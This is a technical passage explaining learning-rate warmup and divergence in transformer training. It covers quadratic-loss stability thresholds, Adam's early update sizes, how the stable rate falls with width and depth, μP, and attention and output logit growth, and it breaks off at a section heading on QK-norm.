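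The shortest successful warmup grew with the peak learning rate, as in the earlier translation experiments, and low rates often needed no warmup. Smaller batches also needed longer warmups. To compare batch sizes, Topollai and Choromanska trained the 100-million-weight model with 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences per batch at peaks of 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.005, without adjusting the peak to the batch size.

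Their analysis of a quadratic loss with random batches likely explains the batch-size effect. If the curvature is spread over many directions and none is very sharp, the highest stable learning rate is roughly 2B divided by the sum of all the curvatures, where B is the number of examples in the batch. Halving the batch then halves the limit. If a single sharp direction with curvature h dominates, the limit is 2B/((B + 2)·h), which is already within 1% of the usual 2/h at a batch of 256. Batch size would therefore matter at these scales only if many directions contribute to the curvature.

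Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that warmup is still needed with a small batch. When they reduced the batch to 490,000 tokens and removed the warmup, the loss spiked almost immediately, and more strongly than before.

Larger models also needed longer warmups. Topollai and Choromanska studied the best warmup rather than the shortest, and looked for the learning rate at which the same warmups would work best for a smaller model as for a larger one. To match the 350-million-weight model at 0.003, the 100-million-weight model needed a rate more than twice as high, 0.007, which was the highest the fit allowed.

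### A minimum warmup for an unstable direction

Topollai and Choromanska derive a formula for the warmup that an unstable run needs. They start from the one-weight model, in which a step at learning rate η multiplies the loss by (1 − ηh)². Here α is the peak learning rate times the curvature h, so the stability threshold is α = 2. T is the total number of steps, and W is the number of warmup steps.

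At the peak rate, with α above 2, each step multiplies the loss by (α − 1)², which is more than 1. The logarithm of the loss therefore rises by

2·ln(α − 1) per step at the peak.

During warmup, η·h passes through every value from 0 to α. It starts out in the stable range, where the loss shrinks, and becomes unstable only near the end. Averaging the logarithm of (1 − ηh)² over this range shows that the log loss falls by

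2 − 2·((α − 1)/α)·ln(α − 1) per warmup step, on average.

To end no higher than it started, the loss must shrink at least as much over the W warmup steps as it grows over the T − W steps at the peak. Solving for the warmup fraction gives

W/T ≥ κ(α) = α·ln(α − 1) / (α + ln(α − 1))

For example, if α is 2.1, then ln(1.1) is 0.0953 and κ is 0.2001/2.1953, or about 9%. Each warmup step lowers the log loss by 1.90 and each peak step raises it by 0.19, so one warmup step offsets ten peak steps.

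| α | Peak rate above the threshold by | Growth in loss per peak step | Peak steps offset by one warmup step | Minimum warmup fraction κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5% | 1.21× | 10 | 9% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 1.44× | 4.9 | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 4× | 0.8 | 56% |
| 4.59 | 130% | 12.9× | 0 | 100% |

At 4.59 times the inverse curvature, warmup no longer shrinks the loss even on average, so above that level no warmup is long enough.

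The formula reproduces the observed trend that higher peaks need longer warmups, but its numbers are not reliable for a real run. It relies on the loss in the unstable direction becoming unrealistically small during warmup. At α = 2.1 and 128,000 steps, the minimum warmup is about 11,700 steps, which would shrink the loss along that direction by a factor of e^22,000, and the remaining steps would then slowly undo this. In a real network, the noise from each new batch keeps pushing the weights off the minimum, so the loss never gets nearly that small. If noise kept the loss from shrinking by more than a factor of ten billion, growth of 21% per step would undo that reduction in about 120 steps, however long the warmup had been.

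Real runs also survive on far less warmup. Topollai and Choromanska trained the 100-million-weight model for a million steps, with batches of 128 sequences, at peaks of 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.005. A warmup of 1,000 steps, or 0.1% of the run, prevented divergence at all three. According to the formula, a warmup that short would be enough only for a peak within 0.05% of the threshold. Either all three peaks were below the threshold, or the curvature adapted to the learning rate, which the formula assumes does not happen. In these experiments, avoiding divergence seems to depend on getting through a fixed early stretch of training, not on the share of the run spent on warmup.

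### The warmup that gives the lowest loss

The warmup that prevents divergence is often much shorter than the one that gives the lowest loss. When Topollai and Choromanska tuned the peak rate and warmup together, the best run for each model had a warmup of between 23% and 39% of its steps:

| Model | Peak learning rate | Best warmup | Share of the run | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 0.004 | 30,000 steps | 23% | 3.404 |
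| 100 million weights | 0.005 | 50,000 steps | 39% | 3.246 |
| 350 million weights | 0.004 | 40,000 steps | 31% | 2.983 |

The same quadratic model suggests why a long warmup could help a run that is already stable. When α is 1.9, just under the threshold, the error flips sign at every peak-rate step and shrinks by only a tenth. During warmup, the learning rate passes through the values that remove this error fastest, so the average warmup step reduces the log of the loss ten times as much as a step at the peak. Along flat directions, a warmup step achieves only about half as much as a peak step. A longer warmup is therefore slower at first but leaves less error in the sharp directions. It becomes more favorable as the run gets longer and the peak rate gets higher.

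Warmup also helps because of the noise from random batches. This noise transfers error from sharp directions, where it would decay quickly, to flat ones, where it decays slowly, and large steps transfer more of it for the same progress. In one calculated example with two directions, a 20-step warmup gave a higher loss than no warmup until step 25, but its loss then settled at about a quarter of the loss without warmup.

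Because the rate stayed constant after warmup in the main experiments, Topollai and Choromanska checked whether a decay at the end would change the ranking of warmup lengths. After 5,000 steps of linear decay, the best warmup was the same in 22 of 30 comparisons and longer in the other eight. They found the same general pattern with Muon, where the best warmup for a 128,000-step run rose from 2,000 steps at the lowest rate they tested to 50,000 at the highest.

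Testing many warmups at full length would be expensive, so Topollai and Choromanska fit a formula to three shorter runs:

L(W, T) = L∞ + A·τ^(−p) + K·τ^(−q)·(W + w₀)^(−s), where τ = T − W/2

L∞ is the loss that the run would approach if it went on forever. The quantity τ counts each warmup step as half a step, since the average learning rate during a linear warmup is half the peak. The term with A is the price of a slow start and grows with W. The term with K is the error that lingers at the peak rate, and it shrinks with W. The constant w₀, fixed at 32 steps, only keeps the formula finite when there is no warmup. The procedure is:

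1. Choose a model size and a peak learning rate.
2. Train three copies with well-separated warmups, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000 steps, for 20,000 or 32,000 steps in total.
3. Fit the six unknown constants to the losses measured after the longest warmup has ended.
4. Insert the intended length of the full run as T and choose the W with the lowest predicted loss.

In runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps, warmups chosen from fits through 32,000 steps gave a final loss averaging 0.0025 nats above that of the best tested warmup. The gap was 0.0138 for a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps and 0.0126 for a fixed 10% warmup. The gap for the chosen warmups depended on which short runs were used, and its average doubled to 0.0052 when all three had warmups near the long end of the range.

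For the million-step runs, three trials of 50,000 steps gave these forecasts:

| Peak learning rate | Forecast warmup | Loss with forecast warmup | Loss with 1,000 steps | Loss with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 800 steps | 3.311 | 3.311 | 3.339 |
| 0.002 | 126,000 steps | 3.338 | 3.402 | 3.340 |
| 0.005 | 451,000 steps | 3.303 | 3.322 | 3.314 |

The gains from a higher peak and longer warmup are small. The best run, with a peak of 0.005 and 45% of training spent on warmup, is only 0.008 nats better than a run with a peak of 0.0005 and the shortest warmup. For an engineer who mainly wants to avoid failure, the lower peak is the better choice.

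The three trials take 150,000 steps, or 15% of a million-step run. For a 128,000-step run, three trials of 32,000 steps would take 75% as many steps as the run itself. Topollai and Choromanska fit only runs that trained successfully, so their method can compare warmups that work but cannot predict divergence. Each model size and peak rate also needs its own three trials.

### Adam's first averages and the size of early updates

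An alternative to the sharpness explanation is that early training needs small steps because Adam's running average of squared gradients, v̂, is based on very few samples at first. If a weight's first few gradients happen to be small, v̂ is too small, and dividing by its square root makes the update too large. On this account, warmup keeps the learning rate low until the average is reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeating their 16-step warmup with Muon, which does not keep an average of squared gradients. The spikes and plateaus remained, so they concluded that AdamW's start-up was not the cause. This is good evidence that unreliable averages are not the whole explanation, but engineers usually apply Muon only to the matrices inside the network and leave the rest to AdamW. In Topollai and Choromanska's Muon runs, AdamW still trained 41 million of the 100 million weights. If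 Zhou and colleagues did the same, part of their model still had AdamW's start-up problem.

Kalra and Barkeshli also dispute that the early instability comes from too few samples. They attribute it to Adam's preconditioned sharpness, which starts high and then falls. Their remedy, GI-Adam, starts the average of squared gradients at the square of the first gradient instead of at zero. If the usual correction for starting at zero stays in place, this makes v̂ too large at first, which shrinks the updates. With β₂ = 0.99, the first update is a tenth of its normal size, the hundredth is about 80%, and the shrinkage has practically gone after 300. The changed starting value then acts as a warmup, so we can't tell from its success whether noisy averages or high curvature caused the problem.

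In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained small GPT models with the optimizers AdamW and Lion. They compared several measures of whether an early update is too large: its length, how far it turns the weight vectors, and how much it changes the network's internal representations (the numbers passed from layer to layer). An earlier version, *Analyzing & Eliminating Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Pre-Training*, found that length alone was not a sufficient criterion and that change relative to the weights or representations worked better.

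Topollai and Choromanska's models start with weights that have a standard deviation of 0.02, and Adam's first update moves every weight by about the learning rate η. Without warmup, a peak rate of 0.001 would therefore change a weight matrix by about 5% of its norm in the first step and turn it by roughly 3 degrees. A peak rate of 0.005 would change it by about 25% and turn it by roughly 14 degrees. With a 1,000-step warmup to 0.005, the first step would change the matrix by only about 0.025%.

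Early updates may also stay large for longer because successive gradients point in similar directions. Kosson and colleagues found that the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit, is small early in training, so even a modest batch gives a gradient with fairly little noise. The ratio that sets Adam's step stays close to 1 when successive gradients point the same way, but is typically about 0.23 at β₁ = 0.9 when they are pure noise. The same learning rate can thus produce steps more than four times as large at the start as later.

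Kosson and colleagues then changed the optimizer to normalize its updates by these measures, which greatly reduced or removed the need for warmup. Controlling the size of early updates is therefore enough, at least in small models. Curvature may still play a role, since smaller updates also keep a run below the stability threshold. The result is also compatible with Zhou and colleagues' Muon result. Muon sets the overall size of an update with little regard to the size of the gradient, so its early steps can be too large relative to the weights even though it doesn't use an unreliable average of squared gradients.

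### Curvature that depends on the loss

Alimisis and colleagues give the curvature explanation a more precise form. They assume that the sharpness at any point is at most

H₀ + H₁·(f − f*)

where f is the current loss, f* is the lowest possible loss, and H₀ and H₁ are constants. They prove that this holds for several simple networks, including small transformers with one attention layer, under conditions on the size or balance of the weights. The safe learning rate then increases as the loss falls. In their analysis of gradient descent it is

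η = 1 / (10·H₀ + 20·H₁·(f − f*))

A fixed learning rate has to be low enough for the curvature at the start of training, when the loss is highest, so it is lower than necessary later. For some classes of loss function, a rising schedule provably reaches a given loss in fewer steps than a fixed one when the starting loss is high.

H₀, H₁ and f* are unknown in practice, so a simpler version uses one constant, C, instead. While the loss is above C, it multiplies the scheduled learning rate by C divided by the current loss. With C = 4, a model whose loss starts at 10.4 begins at 38% of the peak rate and reaches the full rate once its loss has fallen to 4. In language models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, trained with Adam or AdamW, this schedule performed about as well as a linear warmup with a tuned length, and both did better than no warmup.

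Starting at more than a third of the peak rate was gentle enough, which is surprising because a linear warmup starts near zero. However, the models were small, and the team chose both C and the peak rate by trial, so the result is weak evidence of how close the runs were to diverging. The curvature measurements also came from plain stochastic gradient descent, and the proofs do not cover Adam.

The loss-based schedule suggests that the safe learning rate may depend on how far the loss has fallen, and that the number of warmup steps may be a proxy for this. If so, 1,000 warmup steps offer more protection in a run whose loss drops quickly, for example because of larger batches, than in one whose loss drops slowly. A rule that measures warmup only in steps, or as a share of the run, would then be reliable only for runs whose loss falls about as fast as in the runs used to fit it.

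## Why larger models diverge at lower learning rates

Warmup raises the highest learning rate that a given model can use, but that limit tends to fall as models grow. Topollai and Choromanska's larger models needed longer warmups, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reported a similar trend years earlier. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that larger ones needed a smaller learning rate to prevent divergence. For most runs, they set the rate with a rule of thumb:

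η_max ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 · ln N

N is the number of weights, leaving out the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. The paper writes "log" without a base, but the natural logarithm fits its remark that the formula breaks down above 10 billion weights, since the rate then reaches zero at about 12 billion. For two sizes inside the range they studied, the rule gives:

- N = 10 million: 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × 16.12 = 0.00099
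- N = 1 billion: 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × 20.72 = 0.00035

A model with 1 billion weights therefore gets a rate 2.8 times lower than one with 10 million. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by the same 0.00032, which is a quarter of the rate at 1 million weights and almost half of the rate at 100 million.

The rule is based on learning rates that worked, so it does not show how close those runs were to diverging. It also cannot show whether run length matters, because every standard run had 250,000 steps, with 3,000 of warmup. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that a shorter run could use a higher rate, but did not test this. They also suspected that the limit depends on the network's width, through the scale of its initial weights.

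### How updates add up across the width

The width of a transformer, n, is the length of the vector that its layers pass along for each token. Most of the weights sit in matrices whose inputs grow in number with the width, so each output is a weighted sum of about n inputs:

h = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_n·x_n

Suppose a neuron has n inputs, each with a size of about 1. A common initialization draws the weights at random with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The terms in the neuron's weighted sum then have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum has a size of about √n · (1/√n) = 1, whatever the width.

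The changes that Adam makes do not cancel. The gradient for the weight wᵢ is δ·xᵢ, where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to h. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of this gradient and moves the weight by η in the opposite direction. If δ is positive, every weight with a positive input goes down by η and every weight with a negative input goes up by η. Both kinds of change lower h, so they add up:

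change in h = −η · sign(δ) · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_n|), or about η·n in size

Keeping this shift the same in a wider network requires a learning rate that falls as 1/n. Here is the calculation for widths of 768 and 1,536:

| | Width 768 | Width 1,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the initial weights | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Size of the output h at the start | about 1 | about 1 |
| Shift in h after one step at η = 0.001 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
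| Shift if the changes had random signs | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate that shifts h by 0.77 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

At the same learning rate, one step changes the output of the wider of two layers by more than the output's initial size. Warmup makes the first steps smaller, but it does not change how the two widths compare once the learning rate reaches its peak.

In real training, a gradient averages over many tokens and Adam averages over many steps, so the weight changes align only partly with the inputs for any one token. If this alignment got weaker in wider networks, it would undermine the 1/n rule. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) measured the alignment in transformers trained with AdamW. It tended to weaken during training, but even after 2,000 batches it hardly depended on width. In the first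 step, it scaled as about n^(−0.08) in both a feed-forward layer and the output layer, so a 16-fold increase in width would weaken it by only 20%, compared with 75% if the changes had random signs.

The curvature of the loss leads to the same limit for plain gradient descent, at least in a simple case. Haas and colleagues analyze a linear network of width n that multiplies one input by n weights u, multiplies the results by n weights v and adds them up. With initial weights of size 1 for u and 1/√n for v, an input of 1 and a squared-error loss, the sharpness is roughly the sum of all the squared weights, or n + 1. The stability threshold, 2 divided by the sharpness, is then 0.0026 at width 768 and 0.0013 at width 1,536. Small networks can recover from a rate above their threshold because the sharpness drops. But if the rate is constant during training and shrinks more slowly than 1/n as width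 grows, then at large enough widths both the loss and the sharpness of this network rise at the start, and the run diverges.

### Maximal update parametrization

If a single learning rate is lowered as 1/n, the parts of the network where the shift does not grow with width learn more slowly as the network gets wider. Each entry of an embedding table acts on one token at a time, and each gain in a layer normalization (a trainable number that rescales one entry of a vector) acts on one input, so a step of η changes their outputs by about η at any width. Haas and colleagues measured this slowdown in GPT-style models, where updates to the embeddings and the last layer normalization shrank as 1/n while updates to the other layers they tracked held steady.

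Maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, avoids this by giving different parts of the network different learning rates and initial weights. For Adam, the rate for each matrix is a base rate divided by the number of inputs per output. Suppose an engineer has found that 0.001 works at width 768 and now wants to train a model of width 1,536:

| Part of the network | Learning rate at width 768 | Learning rate at width 1,536 | Initial weights at width 1,536 |
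|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, gains and biases | 0.001 | 0.001 | same size |
| Matrices inside the network | 0.001 | 0.0005 | smaller by a factor of √2 |
| Output matrix | 0.001 | 0.0005 | smaller by a factor of 2 |

As width increases, the initial weights of the output matrix shrink faster than usual, because otherwise the output scores would grow. AdamW multiplies the weight decay constant by the learning rate, so wherever the rate halves, the constant has to double to have the same effect.

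With μP, an engineer can tune the base learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. Finding that rate still takes a sweep. The usual μP rules compensate only for changes in width, so they don't cover longer runs, and deeper networks need further adjustments.

μP also does not remove every instability at high learning rates. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied μP to transformers of several sizes, scaling rates relative to a model of width 256. As intended, the best learning rate stayed about the same as the models grew. But μP did not improve the final loss or make the models less sensitive to a badly chosen rate. At high rates they still needed qk-layernorm, which normalizes the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that an attention layer multiplies together. A base rate that works well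 in a small μP model is therefore a reasonable choice for a wide one, but it does not show how much higher the rate could go before the wide model fails.

### Controlled divergence

Most language models use standard parametrization, which means ordinary initial weights and the same learning rate for every layer. Earlier theory predicted that training becomes unstable with this setup if the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n as the network's width n grows, but the rates that work best in practice often fall only as 1/√n. Haas and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layer and the loss function.

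Under plain gradient descent, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit (a raw score that the softmax turns into a probability) is about 1, so one step at learning rate η shifts the logits of a network of width n by about η·n. In a hidden layer, the gradient is also multiplied by output weights of size 1/√n, so the shift is about η·√n. The shift in the logits therefore grows with width if the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n, while the shift in the hidden layers grows only if it falls more slowly than 1/√n.

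With a squared-error loss, growing logits make training diverge. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the logit minus its target, so a logit of 1,000 with a target of 1 has a slope of 999. The next update is then far too large, which makes the logit grow further and the following update larger still. With cross-entropy, growing logits make the model overconfident, but the slope stays between −1 and 1 because it is the predicted probability minus the target.

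This leaves a regime that Haas and colleagues call controlled divergence, in which the logits grow with width but the activations (the numbers passed between layers) do not. Despite the name, a run in this regime still trains. The failure they call catastrophic instability begins when the activations grow as well. The boundaries depend on how quickly the learning rate falls with width:

| Regime | Logits | Activations | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
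|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | bounded | bounded | 1/n or faster | n^(−3/2) or faster |
| Controlled divergence | grow | bounded | 1/√n, or faster but short of 1/n | 1/n, or faster but short of n^(−3/2) |
| Catastrophic instability | grow | grow | slower than 1/√n | slower than 1/n |

In the catastrophic regime, the growth compounds from layer to layer. If the learning rate for plain gradient descent falls only as n^(−1/4) and the width n grows 16-fold, the shift doubles in the first affected hidden layer, quadruples in the next, and grows eightfold in the one after that. The larger activations produce larger gradients, which make the next step worse.

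These results describe how the learning-rate limit changes with width in very wide networks after a fixed number of steps, but they don't give its value. Haas and colleagues prove the stable and controlled cases for plain gradient descent on simple feed-forward networks, argue the catastrophic case heuristically, and only outline the proof for Adam.

The growth in the logits may also be hard to see in language models. When the learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the width, Adam's logits grow because the initial output weights amplify changes in the activations by a factor of about 1 + √(n/V), where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this factor is 1.12 at width 768 and 1.29 at width 4,096, a rise of 14%. If the vocabulary were much smaller than the width, the factor would more than double over the same range. Consistent with this, Haas and colleagues found no explosion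 of the logits in their GPT-style models at such a rate, although the theory for very wide networks predicts one.

### How fast the limit falls in language models

To measure the limit, Haas and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-style models with widths from 256 to 4,096, or 30 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each run had 10,681 steps of 131,072 tokens, with a 700-step warmup and a cosine decay. They called a learning rate unstable if it was above the best rate and gave a loss more than 1 nat higher than the best loss. Many of these unstable runs would fall below Xie and colleagues' threshold, a final loss above 6.

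The exponents below are rounded to the nearest simple value. The last column shows how much the limit would fall as width increases from 256 to 4,096.

| Setup | Largest stable rate falls as | Fall over a 16-fold increase in width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1/√n | 4 times |
| AdamW | 1/√n | 4 times |
| AdamW, layer-normalization gains frozen | 1/n | 16 times |
| AdamW, no qk-layernorm | faster than 1/n | more than 16 times |

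The second row conflicts with the width argument, which predicts that the limit falls as 1/n for Adam. That prediction holds only when the gains are not trainable. Haas and colleagues conclude that trainable gains stabilize training at high rates, which would help to explain why almost all modern models have them, but they do not derive the effect. It may be partly because normalization shrinks any vector that has grown too large before the next layer uses it. The last row is the least certain, because they could not afford to test wider models. The limit still fell faster than 1/n even with a longer warmup.

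The AdamW results come from one run per setting, so a single unlucky spike could move the apparent limit. Still, the size of the effect matches what engineers have done. Doubling the width at the same depth quadruples the number of weights. The rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues lowers the rate by 29% between 100 million and 400 million weights, and by 40% between 375 million and 1.5 billion. According to Haas and colleagues, the rates that OpenAI reported for its GPT-3 models in 2020 fall with width n as n^(−0.65). That is 36% per doubling, compared with 29% for a 1/√n rule and 50% for a 1/n rule. But people chose these rates, and the larger models also had more layers, so the rates are only loosely comparable with a measured limit.

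Number formats also affect stability. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) compares 32-bit training with training in 6-bit and 8-bit formats. At a learning rate of 0.001, instabilities appeared in every format, and larger models failed earlier in training. At 0.0005, high-precision training remained stable up to larger model sizes than low-precision training. A learning rate limit measured in 32 bits may therefore be too high for the same model in 8 bits.

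### Depth

The number of weights N in a transformer is roughly 12·L·n², where L is the number of layers and n is the width, so models with very different shapes can get the same learning rate from a rule based on N alone. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288, and compared it with one that had 48 layers and a width of 1,600. These models have 1.3 billion and 1.5 billion weights, so the rule of thumb gives them almost the same rate, 0.00031 and 0.00029. If width alone set the limit, a 1/n rule would give the wider model a rate 2.7 times lower than the narrower one's. The critical rate in Xie and colleagues' divergence rule also depends on N and not on shape.

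Adding layers also increases the effect of each update. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, so the changes an update makes to the layers' outputs accumulate. Going from 12 to 48 layers at the same learning rate makes the total change four times as large if the layers' changes point in the same direction, and twice as large if their directions are unrelated. Several research groups have therefore proposed extending μP by multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/√L or 1/L, where L is the number of layers. According to a literature survey by Haas and colleagues, transformer experiments by Dey and colleagues in 2025 supported 1/L.

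Wortsman and colleagues compared the effects of depth and width by making one series of models deeper at a fixed width of 512 and another wider at a fixed depth of 6 layers. They measured each model's learning-rate sensitivity, the average gap between its final loss and its best loss across seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They assigned exploded runs the loss of an untrained model. Sensitivity rose faster with depth than with width. This suggests that deeper models diverge at lower learning rates, but the average also includes rates that were merely too low or somewhat too high, so it does not show the rate at which divergence begins. At the largest size, the deeper model still reached a lower loss than the wider one.

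Depth can also change how strongly width affects the largest stable learning rate. Haas and colleagues trained simple feed-forward networks to recognize handwritten digits, using plain gradient descent. With two, three or four layers, the largest stable rate stayed about constant as the networks got wider. With six to ten, its scaling moved increasingly towards the 1/√n that the theory predicts. In photo classification, networks with up to six layers tolerated a constant rate as width grew, but those with eight or ten did not. Haas and colleagues explain that a network can recover when a few hidden layers blow up, partly by switching off many of its units, but not when many layers blow up at once. A limit measured in a shallow trial model could therefore be misleading for a deep one, even at the same width.

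*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest report of a depth effect. It describes the MIST models, transformers with up to 1.8 billion weights that learn to fill in hidden parts of text descriptions of molecules. In some runs the loss spiked and never came back down, so the model failed to converge. To find the cause, the team varied the architecture and training settings one after another. The spikes did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers, and they seemed more likely as depth increased. Changing the hardware, number format or tokenizer made no difference. Smaller batches made the spikes occur earlier, and stronger weight decay only delayed them.

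The ten-layer figure probably does not carry over to language models. The MIST models process the whole text at once, unlike a model that predicts the next token, and the team trained them with LAMB, a variant of Adam for very large batches. The team also does not report how many runs it did at each depth. It made the deep models trainable without changing their depth, by normalizing the inputs to each layer and lowering β₂ so that the running average of squared gradients adapted more quickly. Depth therefore probably exposed a weakness in the setup and did not impose a fixed limit.

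### The largest stable rate and the best rate

The largest stable learning rate is the highest one at which a model still trains, while the best rate is the one that gives the lowest final loss. Reports of a learning rate that scales with model size often refer to the best rate, which is easier to measure because finding it requires no failed runs.

In deep networks, the best learning rate and the largest stable one often move together. Haas and colleagues found that both fell as 1/√n for their GPT-style models trained with plain gradient descent. They argue that hidden layers in a wide network learn properly only close to the stability limit, because their updates vanish if the rate falls faster. An engineer who tunes for the lowest loss would then end up close to divergence without intending to.

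In other cases, the best learning rate is far below the rate at which training diverges. Cai and colleagues' largest model did best at a peak of 0.0025 but still finished training at 0.04. With Adam, Haas and colleagues also found a wide band of high rates at which simple networks still trained but did worse, which blurs the boundary between successful training and divergence. The highest usable rate also depends heavily on the architecture. With qk-layernorm, Wortsman and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion weights at a rate of 0.3, whereas the rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues gives 0.0003 for that size. Without qk-layernorm, their larger models diverged at lower rates.

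The best learning rate can also be too high for stable training. In the MIST models, a much lower rate prevented the spikes but slowed training and raised the final loss, so the team needed other fixes to get both stability and a good result.

Scaling up a model risks divergence when the learning-rate limit falls faster than the rate an engineer uses. Suppose the limit is four times the chosen rate at width 256. If the limit falls as 1/n and the engineer lowers the rate only as 1/√n, the limit is twice the rate at width 1,024 and equal to it at width 4,096. The results of Haas and colleagues suggest that this can happen in transformers. Without qk-layernorm, the limit fell so fast that it may eventually drop below the rate at which the model learns best.

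## Instabilities in attention and output layers, and reproducing them in small models

The width argument leaves out the softmax functions in a transformer's attention layers and at its output. In both places, the logits can grow during training until the run fails. Qk-layernorm prevents this in attention, which probably explains why the learning-rate limit falls so much faster without it.

### Scaling and shifting three logits

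Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 therefore give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The table shows what happens when the logits grow in different ways:

| Change | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| Multiply by 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 99.995%, 0.005%, about 0% |
| Add 1,000 | 1,002, 1,001, 1,000 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
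| Add 1,000 and round to bfloat16 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Attention layers fail when their logits are scaled up, which widens the gaps between them until one entry receives almost all the attention weight. Output layers can fail when all their logits shift by the same amount. This shift doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss doesn't penalize it, and it does harm only once rounding erases the differences between logits.

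### Why attention logits grow first

In an attention layer, each position in the text gathers information from the positions before it. Position i has a query vector qᵢ, and every position j has a key vector kⱼ. The layer computes a logit for each pair,

zᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. Softmax turns the logits for position i into shares that add up to 1, and the layer uses these shares to average the information held at the other positions.

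When the logits are very large, each position attends almost entirely to one token. The layer also loses most of its ability to correct this, because the slope of an attention share p with respect to its own logit is p·(1 − p), which is 0.22 for a share of 67% but only 0.00005 for a share of 99.995%.

Attention logits are especially prone to growth because they depend quadratically on the weights. Doubling the weights that produce both the queries and the keys quadruples the logits, whereas doubling an ordinary weight matrix only doubles its output. Wortsman and colleagues found no other quantity in their models with this quadratic dependence. Under Adam the weights move roughly like a random walk, and their typical size late in training depends mainly on the learning rate. Once this growth outweighs the initial weights, a learning rate ten times higher could make the logits about a hundred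 times larger.

Their measurements support this account. The queries and keys got larger, rather than only pointing in more similar directions. The same instability appeared in a variant of attention without softmax, so the collapse onto one token can't be the whole cause.

### Why output logits drift together

If the second of the three tokens above is correct, the slopes of the loss with respect to the output logits are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, which sum to zero before rounding. Plain gradient descent on the logits would therefore not change their average.

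Adam breaks this balance. Its first step would move the three logits by −η, +η and −η, so their average would fall by η/3. In later steps, the updates still don't cancel, because frequent tokens have larger gradients than rare ones and Adam divides each token's update by a different number.

In a real model the optimizer changes the output embeddings, one vector per vocabulary entry, and the model multiplies each one by its final hidden state to get the logits. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) note in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that the average logit is the average embedding times the hidden state, so drift in the average embedding shifts the average logit. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, suggest that higher learning rates amplify the drift because each update contributes more, and longer runs amplify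 it because more updates add up. This drift differs from the controlled divergence that Haas and colleagues describe, in which growing logits make the model overconfident.

### Provoking both failures on a small scale

Engineers first reported these failures in very large models, where experiments are expensive. Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2023 that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. They trained GPT-style models with up to 4.8 billion weights, mostly for 100,000 steps of 131,072 tokens, with a 5,000-step warmup and cosine decay. For each size they plotted the final loss against seven peak rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The loss jumps at the rate where training diverges, so comparing the plots shows how that rate changes with model size.

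Written as a formula, their learning-rate sensitivity is:

sensitivity = average over the seven rates of [ min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ* ]

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at peak rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the best loss at any of the seven rates. Suppose a model reaches 3.3, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.2 at the five lower rates and explodes at the two highest. With a vocabulary of 32,101, ℓ₀ is about 10.4, so the gaps above ℓ* are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2, 7.4 and 7.4, and the sensitivity, their mean, is 2.2. If a fix brings the last two losses down to 3.4 and 3.8, the sensitivity falls to 0.26.

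Most of the sensitivity comes from the exploded runs, so a large value usually means that training failed at some learning rates. A small value is harder to interpret because, as Wortsman and colleagues note, a model that learned nothing at any rate would score zero.

Without qk-layernorm, the attention failure became more common as models grew wider or deeper. Two models about a thousandfold apart in size both diverged as their attention logits grew. Below the point of divergence, the curves with and without qk-layernorm were indistinguishable, so qk-layernorm extended the usable range of learning rates without changing results within it.

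The output failure appeared in models that already had qk-layernorm, so stabilizing attention does not prevent it. In a model with 2.4 million weights and a peak learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative and the loss diverged. This happened towards the end of training, whereas attention logits grow early. Models of every size showed the failure when the optimizer had no weight decay. Adding weight decay helped the larger models, and a penalty called z-loss resolved it.

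With both fixes, other settings mostly affected the quality of results within the usable range of learning rates, not the extent of that range. Warmup was an exception, since the larger models still needed a long one to train at 0.3. Halving or doubling the number of steps had little effect on sensitivity, and so did using larger batches on the same amount of text. This is only weak evidence against an effect of run length, because a model without the fixes might behave differently, and 200,000 steps of this size cover only 26 billion tokens.

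### What QK-norm does

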